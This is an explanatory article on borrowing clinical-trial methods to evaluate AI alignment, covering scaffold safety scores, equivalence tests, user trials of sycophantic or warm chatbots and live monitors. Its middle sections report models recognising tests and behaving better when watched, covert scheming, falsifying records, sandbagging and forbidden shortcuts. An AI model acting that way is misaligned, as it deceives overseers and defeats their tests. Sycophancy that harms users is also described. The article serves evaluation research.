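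Removing names doesn't hide a model's style, so researchers should ask the raters afterwards to guess which arm they were rating. Bang's blinding index, which Gringras recommends reporting, is roughly the share of right guesses minus the share of wrong ones. A value near 0 suggests blinding worked. A high value is harder to interpret, because raters may have guessed correctly just from one model's better behaviour.

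### Six models and 60,112 answers

Gringras applied blinding and several other methods from clinical trials to a related question, which was whether a model's safety scores change when a scaffold surrounds it. He registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, then answered questions from four safety benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals. Each model answered largely the same questions directly and through three scaffolds:

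- *ReAct* lets the model reason in steps and call simple tools, such as a calculator.
- *Multi-agent* has a second copy of the model criticise the first copy's draft.
- *Map-reduce* splits the question into parts, sends each part to a separate call of the model, and combines the results.

| Set-up | Safe answers | Difference from direct, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | |
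| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Some of this loss of safety came from the way the test worked, because most questions were multiple-choice and the calls that handled the parts rarely received the answer options. When Gringras restored the options on 200 questions for five models, four recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, and Llama 4 recovered none.

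This led him to test the format itself by having five models answer 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. From multiple-choice to open-ended form, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3% and that of unbiased answers from 94.3% to 99.2%, while correct answers on a general knowledge test fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. The least sycophantic model was GPT-5.2 in multiple-choice form and Opus 4.6 in open-ended form. However, a program scored the multiple-choice answers and an LLM judge scored the open-ended ones, so the gaps of about 5 to 20 points between the two forms combine the effects of format and scoring.

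In the main study, a program scored 80.7% of answers against a key, which needs no blinding. Gringras removed traces of the scaffold and model from the remaining answers before Gemini 3 Flash judged them. Opus 4.6 re-scored a sample and agreed on 94.7% of labels (κ = 0.86). This agreement is reassuring, but both judges came from model families under test. In a much smaller check by GPT-5.2, kappa on the same benchmark was only 0.49. Gringras acknowledges that blinded human re-scoring would be a stronger check of the open-ended scores.

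The choice of scoring rule had a large effect. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, although the registered plan specified an LLM judge. The two methods agreed poorly (κ = 0.35), and phrase-matching would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, 39.3% of the sub-calls examined appeared to leak information under phrase-matching, compared with 4.4% under the judge. Phrase-matching also made DeepSeek V3.2 appear to soften by 14.2 points on borderline requests, whereas the judge's labels moved 3.6 points in the opposite direction.

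Gringras departed from the plan in other ways. He added a sixth model, replaced the registered statistical model with a simpler one, and ran far fewer alternative analyses than planned. He added new sycophancy questions after realising that the original ones tested factual knowledge about AI. He excluded 2,696 of 62,808 records, 2,000 of them because the provider had served the wrong Gemini model. A configuration error halved the planned length limit for scaffolded answers, which may have cut some of them short.

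None of this is likely to explain a 7.3-point drop, but the 0.8-point effects are less secure. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. With that model excluded from the analysis, the map-reduce drop was 5.6 points and the two small effects were no longer statistically significant. Readers can judge this only because he registered a plan and listed his departures from it.

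### "No evidence of harm" and "evidence of no harm"

A test may find no statistically significant difference in how often models with and without constitutional training refuse harmless requests because it was too small to detect one. To show that the training doesn't make a model less helpful in this respect, a developer needs a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any increase in refusals that would matter.

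Researchers can establish this with an equivalence test. Before the trial, they set an equivalence margin, the largest difference they will treat as too small to matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a true difference below the margin's lower limit and one to rule out a true difference above its upper limit. In practice, they check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Gringras set the margin at 2 points in either direction because he thought this was the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to release a model. His results include all four possible combinations of significance and equivalence.

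| Comparison with direct answers | Difference in points (90% interval) | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, all benchmarks | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.3) | Yes | Yes |
| ReAct, sycophancy | +0.3 (−1.1 to +1.7) | No | Yes |
| Map-reduce, sycophancy | +0.2 (−1.5 to +2.1) | No | No |
| Map-reduce, social bias | −8.3 (−9.2 to −7.5) | Yes | No |

The estimate for map-reduce on sycophancy is the closest to zero, but its interval extends just past the margin, so it doesn't establish equivalence. The overall ReAct effect is real but too small to matter by Gringras's standard.

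An average can meet the equivalence margin even when results on individual benchmarks do not. The multi-agent scaffold was equivalent to direct answers overall, but it lowered scores by 7.6 points on social bias and raised them by 4.1 on truthfulness. Only 4 of the 12 comparisons on single benchmarks met the margin. Averaging over models also hides differences. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

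The margin also has to suit the outcome. If a model gives safe answers 70% of the time, a 2-point drop raises unsafe answers from 30% to 32%. If it gives safe answers 98% of the time, the same drop doubles unsafe answers from 2% to 4%. In the running example, affirmed delusions occur in 0.01% of live conversations, so under a 2-point margin a 200-fold increase would count as no meaningful difference. A margin for rare harms should be a ratio, or a difference per 100,000 conversations.

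### Specification curves

Even a blinded analyst has to make choices that others could reasonably make differently, such as whether an unreadable answer counts as unsafe. A specification curve shows how much those choices affect the results. Researchers list the defensible options, run the analysis with every combination, and plot the results from smallest to largest.

Gringras's main curve combines three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways of treating unreadable answers, giving 18 analyses. Map-reduce significantly lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18, by between 27% and 49%, while ReAct's effect was significant in 12. In a broader, exploratory curve that varied nine choices, map-reduce lowered the odds in 249 of the 256 analyses that included it. The direction of the multi-agent scaffold's small effect depends on the analyst's choices. The scaffold slightly lowered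 safety in the main analysis but significantly improved it in 74.2% of the broader curve's analyses.

Analysing the same answers in 18 ways doesn't replicate a result 18 times, and a specification curve can't reveal an error that all the analyses share. In a side experiment, Gringras's software mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer option. This error contributed to a 48-point gap between two commercial agent frameworks, which shrank to 15 points when he fixed it. He found the error by reading the raw answers, as the specification curve had not detected it.

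### When the model recognises the test

Blinding the judge and the analyst doesn't stop a model from recognising a test and behaving differently. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". A patient who guesses that she is taking the real drug may report fewer symptoms, but her guess is unlikely to change whether she has a heart attack. A model's guess that it is being tested can directly change the behaviour that researchers are trying to measure.

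The measured rate of misbehaviour is a weighted average:

measured rate = a × r(aware) + (1 − a) × r(unaware)

where a is the share of tests that the model recognises and r is its rate of misbehaviour in each situation. Suppose the usual model affirms delusions in 2% of the test conversations it recognises and 12% of the others. If it recognises 20% of them, its measured rate is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 12 = 10%. Now suppose constitutional training changes nothing except that the model recognises 70%. The measured rate becomes 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5%. The technique appears to halve affirmed delusions but has no effect in real use. Randomising the training runs wouldn't remove this error, because the training itself caused the extra recognition.

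Tests can also make models look worse than they are in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures how well models detect tests, notes that a model may behave badly because it realises that actions in a simulation have no consequences. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them what the test measured changed their results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was right or wrong.

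Newer models may respond differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line to a task, identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely moved, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, but the difference is large enough that researchers shouldn't assume one model's response to a test applies to the next. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats detecting a test and changing behaviour in response as separate questions.

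### Training models not to scheme

A joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, shows how hard it can be to separate a technique's effect from the effect of a model recognising a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. As a stand-in, the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained o3 and o4-mini to read a set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting.

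The tests covered more than 180 scenarios, which other researchers had built independently of the training scenarios. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, a reduction of about 97% in each. On a separate set of conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a reduction of 55%. The difference between these reductions may only reflect the different methods used to measure them. We would also expect such a difference if the models recognised the artificial scenarios more easily than the conversations.

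The trained models recognised tests more often. To find out whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions rose when they removed thoughts about being tested and fell when they inserted them. This is good evidence that recognition affects behaviour, but it doesn't measure how much of the 97% reduction recognition explains.

If training had changed nothing except recognition, o3 would still have acted covertly in at least 13% of the tests it didn't recognise. For recognition alone to explain the overall rate of 0.4%, o3 would have had to recognise about 97% of the tests, since 0.4 / 13 is about 3%. This rough calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every scenario. If it mainly recognised the ones in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, a much smaller share would be enough.

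OpenAI also found that recognition rises during ordinary capability training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a 2026 follow-up with Apollo Research, examined a stage of o3's training that came before any safety training. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The paper treats this as part of a broader habit it calls metagaming, or reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. A placebo arm with the same amount of training but no principles against deception would show how much of the later rise came from the anti-scheming training.

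Metagaming and misbehaviour sometimes rose or fell together. Between the end of capability training and release, metagaming in a scenario about falsifying records fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a scenario about deliberately underperforming, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The first result is not clear evidence of success, because OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or had only stopped writing such thoughts down.

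### Making tests harder to recognise

The obvious remedy is a more realistic test. Souly and colleagues at AISI built a simulated workplace where a model acts as a research assistant at an AI company. They copied the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and based the tasks on their own staff's use of it. They showed models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was the test. Most models did no better than guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time.

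Models recognised the same simulation much more easily when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, and they often pointed to the high stakes and sensitive subject. Souly and colleagues distinguish two causes of recognition. One is an unrealistic environment, which better software can reduce. The other is the task itself, and recognition from this cause may be unavoidable if models rarely meet such tasks in real use. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering.

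Realistic prompts work best in tests of ordinary behaviour and leave the most bias in tests of rare, serious misconduct. The running example is a favourable case because people discuss delusions with chatbots, so researchers can base tests on real conversations. OpenAI's deployment simulation does this, and models recognised it as a test less often than they recognised conventional tests.

Some testing tools introduce another bias. The tool AISI adapted can rewind a conversation and try again if the model mentions a test. Keeping only the final attempt makes recognition look rarer than it was, so Souly and colleagues also report results across all attempts. In a trial, rewinding would discard more conversations from whichever arm's model recognised tests more often.

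### Measuring recognition and adjusting for it

Researchers can count how often each model mentions a test, but a model may recognise one without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that knowledge of evaluations acquired in training may make models behave more safely even when they never voice suspicion. The count is also unreliable when researchers can't see a model's reasoning, as was the case when Souly and colleagues recorded no mentions of testing by GPT-5. If a technique changes what a model writes, the size of the error will differ between arms.

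Tools that read a model's internal activity can detect some cases where the model recognises a test without saying so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used such tools on Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that recognition had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the company gave little indication of whether this made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot correct the test results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model being assessed appeared to recognise the tests.

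Dropping the conversations in which a model mentioned a test and comparing the rest can create a false effect, much as dropping users who switch models can. Suppose half the test conversations are blatant and half are subtle, and the usual model recognises neither kind. It affirms delusions in 18% of the blatant ones and 2% of the subtle ones, or 10% overall. The constitutional model affirms delusions at the same rates but recognises every blatant test. Dropping the recognised conversations leaves only subtle ones in its arm, with a rate of 2%, so the technique appears to cut affirmed delusions by 80%.

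In a laboratory test, unlike a drug trial, researchers can work around this by giving both models the same prompts and keeping only those that neither model recognised as a test. In the example, this leaves the subtle prompts in both arms, with a rate of 2% in each, and the false effect disappears. But the result applies only to subtle prompts, and the models may still have recognised some of them without saying so.

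Researchers can also randomise which of each model's test conversations include a statement that it is being tested. If constitutional training reduces affirmed delusions by the same amount with and without the statement, test recognition is less likely to explain the reduction. But if a model already treats the conversations as a test, the statement will change its behaviour little, so a small difference between the versions doesn't prove that recognition has no effect on the results.

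A live trial avoids most of these difficulties because its conversations are real use, although models occasionally reason about oversight there too. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the model's turns. Affirmed delusions are also rare, so researchers should check whether the two coincide more often in one arm than in the other.

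## Trials that assign people to differently behaving models

A live trial can record what happens to users as well as what the model writes. Several research groups have randomly assigned people to versions of a chatbot that differ in one trait, such as warmth or readiness to agree, and then measured participants' feelings, intentions and well-being. So far, these trials are the closest equivalent to a clinical trial of alignment. They test how a model's behaviour affects its users, which is one link in the chain from benchmark score to harm.

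### Five doses of warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. At one extreme, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user; at the other, it was formal and impersonal.

The researchers controlled how relationship-seeking the model was with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity as it writes. They trained the vector on pairs of answers, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. Adding the vector makes relationship-seeking answers more likely, and subtracting it makes relationship-avoiding answers more likely. They set the dose by multiplying the vector by a number, λ. The trial used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, at five doses: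 −1, −0.5, 0 (the unmodified model), 0.5 and 1.

A system prompt would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a model to ignore its prompt. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked the model to change its style halfway through a conversation. On a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, prompted models shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points and strongly steered ones by less than 0.25. Participants therefore had little power to change how relationship-seeking their assigned model was.

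In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the model as more relationship-seeking at each higher dose of the vector and about equally coherent throughout. Scores on most of 12 benchmarks stayed within 2–5% of the unmodified model's at the doses used in the trial, but sycophancy rose from 36.9% to 88.6% over a slightly wider range of doses (−1.5 to 1.5). Because the more relationship-seeking models were also more sycophantic, the trial cannot separate the effects of the two traits.

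In the main trial, 2,028 British adults, representative of the census in age, gender and ethnicity, signed up to talk to their assigned model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomised whether they discussed emotional or political topics and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. At least one conversation was completed by 1,996 people, and 1,820 completed the final session, with no sign that dropout differed between arms. Another 1,506 people had a single session, and 86.5% of them returned for a follow-up about a month later. Kirk and colleagues did not randomise people between the four-week and single-session groups, so comparisons between those groups are observational.

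The table compares the two warmer doses with the two colder ones in the four-week trial. SD stands for standard deviation.

| Outcome | Warmer minus colder | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was (0–100) | +7.40 | Yes |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | +5.44 | Yes |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.22 | No |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended (0–100) | +6.04 | Yes |
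| Feeling understood by the model (0–100) | +10.34 | Yes |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.83 | Yes |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD | No |
| Social health | +0.04 SD | No |

People liked the warmer models more and grew more attached to them, but their health did not benefit. Participants' sadness at parting grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose the model, and they felt less understood over time. At the end, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. This measured behaviour rather than questionnaire answers, and showed no significant average difference between the warmer and colder models.

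Kirk and colleagues also looked for people whose sadness at parting rose while their enjoyment fell, a pattern they treat as a possible sign of dependence. They estimated one extra case for every 23 people given a warmer model instead of a colder one. This evidence is weaker than that for the average effects because it comes from a one-sided test (p = 0.025) and the pattern is not a clinical diagnosis.

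The null result for emotional health is more informative than many because its 95% confidence interval, −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, excludes all but a very small average effect. It doesn't exclude serious harm to a few people. If warmth had worsened the emotional health of one user in 1,000 by two standard deviations, the average would have changed by only 0.002 standard deviations. About 800 people received the warmer doses, so the trial might not have included any such user.

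### What a dose-response adds

Confounding can create a dose-response pattern in observational studies, as it did for coffee and pancreatic cancer. Kirk and colleagues guarded against this by assigning the dose at random.

Graded doses also help to identify what causes an effect. If researchers had compared only the unmodified model with one steered model, any difference might have come from warmth or from damage that steering does regardless of direction. Such damage should appear at −1 as well as at +1, so an effect that reverses when the steering reverses is much harder to attribute to it.

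Appeal and attachment peaked at a dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because overt displays of emotion by a machine put people off. Toning down a model from 0.5 to 0 would therefore probably reduce attachment, but toning one down from 1 to 0.5 would probably increase it. A trial with only the two extreme doses would have missed the peak. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same trait, and the median model from 2025 matched a dose of 0.28.

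A trial of constitutional training could use the same idea by assigning people to models trained on none, half or all of the usual constitutional documents. Rates of 10, 7 and 5 affirmed delusions per 100,000 conversations, in that order, would strengthen the case that the documents are responsible for the lower rates. Rates of 10, 5 and 5 would suggest that half the documents are enough, and rates of 10, 4 and 8 would suggest that the full set works less well than half.

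### Fading appeal and short-term ratings

In the first session, participants rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people tired of the warmer models and came to like the colder ones more. RLHF usually relies on ratings of single exchanges. A developer that used first-session ratings to set a model's warmth would overstate the lasting advantage of warmth almost threefold. OpenAI acted on similar approval when it released a sycophantic GPT-4o update that had done well in A/B tests.

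Collecting ratings later would reduce the problem but not solve it. After four weeks, people still found the warmer models more engaging, though their health had not benefited. Ratings of helpfulness look more promising, since they barely differed between warmer and colder models, and this stayed stable over the month. However, Kirk and colleagues did not train a model on any of these ratings, so any consequences for training are inferred. Trials of sycophancy also give reason to distrust users' judgements of quality.

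### Sycophancy, with and without a neutral arm

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three pre-registered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read an AI-written reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model over eight turns. The sycophantic model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

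The table gives the effect of the sycophantic replies in points on a seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | People | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
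| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported the first and last of these experiments in a preprint with the same title, and the journal version added the one that varied the supposed author. Neither the tone nor the supposed author significantly changed either outcome, so a friendlier style or a "written by AI" label would probably not protect users.

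The most realistic experiment produced the smallest effects, which is a reason to discount results from imagined situations. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, even though these made them less willing to make amends. A developer that asked users which replies were better would have rewarded the sycophantic ones.

All three experiments compared endorsement with disapproval, so sycophancy may have made people less willing to apologise, disapproval may have made them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral arm because people often took "neutral" replies as quiet agreement. The researchers measured intentions straight after one exchange, so the experiments don't show whether anyone later apologised.

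*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) filled two of these gaps. It included a neutral arm, in which a second call to the model removed validating language from each reply, and it followed people for three weeks. The 1,364 American participants were assigned a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or no AI. Those with an AI were asked to hold 12 conversations with it about personal problems, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, chosen because uncritical agreement could do harm.

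The next table compares the sycophantic arm with the neutral one. Cohen's *d* is the difference divided by the standard deviation between people, and 0.2 is conventionally a small effect.

| Outcome | Status in the plan | Size of effect (*d*) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for AI over close friends and family as a source of advice | Primary | 0.19 | 0.034 |
| Feeling understood by other people | Primary | −0.08 | 0.295 |
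| Intellectual humility | Primary | 0.01 | 0.861 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | Primary | 0.06 | 0.263 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | Exploratory | −0.20 | 0.022 |
| Time spent with other people | Secondary or exploratory | −0.03 | 0.719 |

Only one of the four primary outcomes showed a clear effect. The fall in social satisfaction, from 5.70 to 5.51 on a seven-point scale, was an exploratory result and needs replication before anyone relies on it. The finding about effort came from a separate experiment in which 592 people each had one conversation. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (*d* = 0.18, p = 0.03).

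Ibrahim and colleagues ran another experiment, with 1,099 people, that included the neutral arm that the earlier study lacked. After one conversation about a conflict, people who talked to the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who talked to the neutral AI. Disapproval may therefore explain part of the earlier effects, but this is weak evidence because the two teams measured different outcomes.

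### What the comparison group does

Ibrahim and colleagues gave the no-AI group nothing to do between the opening and closing surveys. Any difference between that group and the others could come from the AI or from spending 12 sessions thinking about personal problems. Asking the no-AI group to write about the same topics in a diary would separate the two effects.

A trial of personal advice used a different control, a conversation about hobbies. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to one of nine arms, each a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In the eight arms other than the control, the model discussed the participant's health, career or relationships. These arms covered every combination of three features: a safety-oriented or minimal prompt, specific or general advice, and access or no access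 to the participant's personal details.

Two to three weeks later, about 75% of people in the advice arms said they had followed the model's advice, compared with about 60% in the hobby arm. Well-being in the advice arms was slightly lower than in the hobby arm immediately after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up (−0.02 on a combined well-being score, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). Because both groups talked to an AI, this result shows that advice was no better or worse for well-being than small talk with the same chatbot, but not how either compares with using no chatbot.

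By the follow-up, about 6% to 8% of participants in each arm had moved above the screening threshold for depression or anxiety, or had got noticeably worse. Without the hobby arm, these cases could have looked like harm caused by the advice.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had no such group. The researchers assigned 981 people to one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three types of conversation for four weeks. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain this.

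Their main analysis also adjusted for how long people used the chatbot each day, which is a weakness because the assigned version affected usage time. People spent 4.35 minutes a day with the text version and 6.16 with the engaging voice. If constitutional training protects users partly by making a model less absorbing, so that they log off sooner, comparing only users who spent equal time with each model would remove that benefit from the result. The main comparison should therefore not adjust for usage time. Fang and colleagues also found that heavier users were lonelier, but the trial did not assign heavy use, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more.

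### No training arms and no clinical harm

These trials changed one trait of a finished model. None compared a model that had received RLHF or constitutional training with a matched model that had not. Such training may change many traits at once. For example, constitutional training might make a model less sycophantic but more inclined to lecture, and the lecturing could cancel the benefit of the reduced sycophancy.

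A developer might combine the two kinds of evidence to estimate how its technique would affect people. If the technique moved a model halfway from sycophantic to neutral, the developer might predict a change in social satisfaction of about 0.1 points, half of the 0.19-point difference. That estimate assumes a straight-line relationship, but the warmth trial found a curve. The result may also depend on how researchers produced the trait, much as it can depend on a single training run. Kirk and colleagues trained 32 steering vectors and used one in the trial. Another vector or prompt might affect people differently.

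The nearest precedent for trial arms that differ by training is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which compares models with and without extra training to change people's political views. One method trained a model on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier study. Another used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model, which predicted how much each turn would change a person's belief. Some models received both. RLHF works similarly, so researchers could adapt this design to alignment by changing the training goal and measuring harm to users instead of persuasion.

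Developers could create the trial arms with little extra effort because, as one expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out, companies often release products in stages already. A developer with a new constitutionally trained model could choose at random which consenting users receive it first, and follow both groups until the rest receive it.

The trials also did not use clinical harms such as hospital admissions, self-harm or psychotic episodes as outcomes, and all recruited from the general population, where these events are rare. The closest measures were the depression and anxiety questionnaires in the advice trial, which have two questions each and cannot replace a diagnosis.

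Protecting participants can remove the harm that a trial is meant to measure. Luettgau and colleagues used a filter to catch and replace harmful advice before anyone saw it. They estimate that without the filter, 22 participants (just under 1%) would have received at least one potentially harmful message. The safety-oriented prompt did not detectably reduce how often the model drafted such advice, but there were too few cases to rule out a modest reduction. The filter also prevented the trial from measuring how the advice would have affected people.

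This conflict is less severe when a trial tests a technique that developers expect to make a model safer, because the control group can use the model already available to the public. Researchers could offer the same crisis support in both arms and count how often people need it. They could also measure the model's behaviour by counting the replies that a filter blocks.

### Lessons from trials of AI access

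Researchers have more experience with human uplift studies, which test whether access to AI improves people's performance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the longest, run for the research organisation Active Site. Over eight weeks, 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks, about half with the internet alone and half with language models as well. The study's methods and the interviews by Paskov and colleagues suggest how to handle four problems that a trial of alignment would share.

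**Control groups that use AI anyway.** Hong and colleagues supplied the laptops and phones and blocked AI tools on the devices and the network. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group later admitted to using AI for help in up to a quarter of sessions. Leaving them out did not change any conclusion. Experts told Paskov and colleagues that they also keep the groups physically apart and, at the end, let participants admit to breaking the rules without penalty.

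Some experts remove rule-breakers from the study. An intention-to-treat analysis would keep them, and researchers could use the amnesty answers for a secondary analysis. In the running example, the developer cannot block rival chatbots on people's own phones, but it can ask both groups each week which ones they used. If 40% of their relevant conversations were with rival chatbots, and the effect on users is proportional to exposure, the trial would measure only about 60% of the full effect.

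**Models that change during the trial.** Hong and colleagues gave the AI group each new model from three companies as it came out, including two in the last 16 days of the trial. A trial of one technique can avoid such changes by keeping the same model versions throughout. Kirk and colleagues could run their own copy of an open model, while Ibrahim and colleagues used a dated version of GPT-4o. Outside researchers who test a commercial product should get the company to guarantee in writing that it will keep the model, system prompt and filters unchanged until the last participant finishes.

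A fixed model becomes outdated. Between January and April 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues used a version from November 2024. A smaller repeat trial, planned from the start and using the current model, would show whether the result still held.

**Dropout.** In the biology trial, 25 of the 153 participants left or missed too many sessions. The main analysis counted them as not having finished the tasks. A committee that did not know who was in which group decided who had attended enough for a separate per-protocol analysis. In that analysis, which covered 128 participants, the AI group did significantly better on one task (p = 0.025), but the difference was not significant among all 153 (p = 0.059).

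A trial that measures whether people finish a task can reasonably count dropouts as failures, but a trial that measures psychotic episodes can't assume that everyone who dropped out had one. Ibrahim and colleagues lost 15.7% of participants in the AI arms and used a statistical method that assumes those who left resemble participants with similar recorded data who stayed. That assumption fails if people leave because the model upset them. Researchers should therefore pay participants to answer the final survey even if they have stopped using the chatbot.

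Researchers should also calculate how different the people who dropped out would have to be from those who stayed to overturn the result. Suppose each arm has 1,000 people and loses 100. Among those who remain, 60 in the usual arm and 40 in the constitutional arm become more certain of a delusion. The benefit would disappear only if, among the dropouts, at least 20 more people had worsened in the constitutional arm than in the usual arm. Researchers can then use what they know about why people left to judge whether that is plausible.

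Some people are more skilled at using chatbots and get much more out of them. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training before assigning them to groups, so that the training could not differ between groups. Use still ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Such differences add noise and limit which users the result applies to.

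Training participants could hide the benefit of a safer model in an alignment trial, because people who have learned how chatbots flatter and make mistakes may be harder to mislead than ordinary users. It would be better to measure participants' experience with AI beforehand and randomise separately within experienced and inexperienced groups, as some of the experts also do. The developer could then report the effect for each group without changing how either normally uses the app.

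## Trials of monitors and other safeguards on live traffic

A developer can test a monitor more easily than a training method, because it can switch the monitor on for some accounts and off for others without training a second model. Evaluations of such systems, however, usually measure accuracy, which does not show whether anyone is better off. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) note in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* that assessments of automated moderation typically use precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, or sensitivity, the share of rule-breaking content that the system flags.

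### More early cancers, but no fewer deaths

Medical screening has the same problem. More than 90% of women survive ovarian cancer found at stage I, compared with 27% at stage III, so finding the disease earlier seemed likely to save lives. *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that tested this on 202,638 British women. A quarter had a yearly blood test, followed by a scan if the result was worrying. Another quarter had a yearly scan, and half had no screening.

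After about 16 years, the blood-test group had 47% more stage I cancers and 25% fewer stage IV cancers than the unscreened group. But 296 of its 50,625 women (0.58%) had died of the disease, compared with 619 of 101,314 (0.61%) without screening, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.58). Menon and colleagues explain that late cancers had not fallen far enough. Stages III and IV together were only 10% less common, and the confidence interval included zero difference.

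Screening can also do harm. An economic analysis of the same trial, *Cost-effectiveness of screening for ovarian cancer amongst postmenopausal women*, estimated from 11 years of data that the harms of treating false positives, and of treating women with cancer earlier, outweighed any benefit over that period.

A monitor's flag, like a positive medical test, helps only if it leads to useful action. Anthropic runs a classifier on its Claude app that looks for conversations about suicide or self-harm and shows a banner with helpline details. An Anthropic help page cites evidence that crisis counselling reduces distress, but people who see the banner must first contact a helpline. Suppose 100 people in crisis use the app and the classifier flags 90. If a tenth of those flagged contact a helpline because of the banner, and counselling prevents harm to a third of those who do, three people benefit.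 Raising the classifier's sensitivity from 90% to 99% would increase that to 3.3, while doubling the share who make contact would increase it to six.

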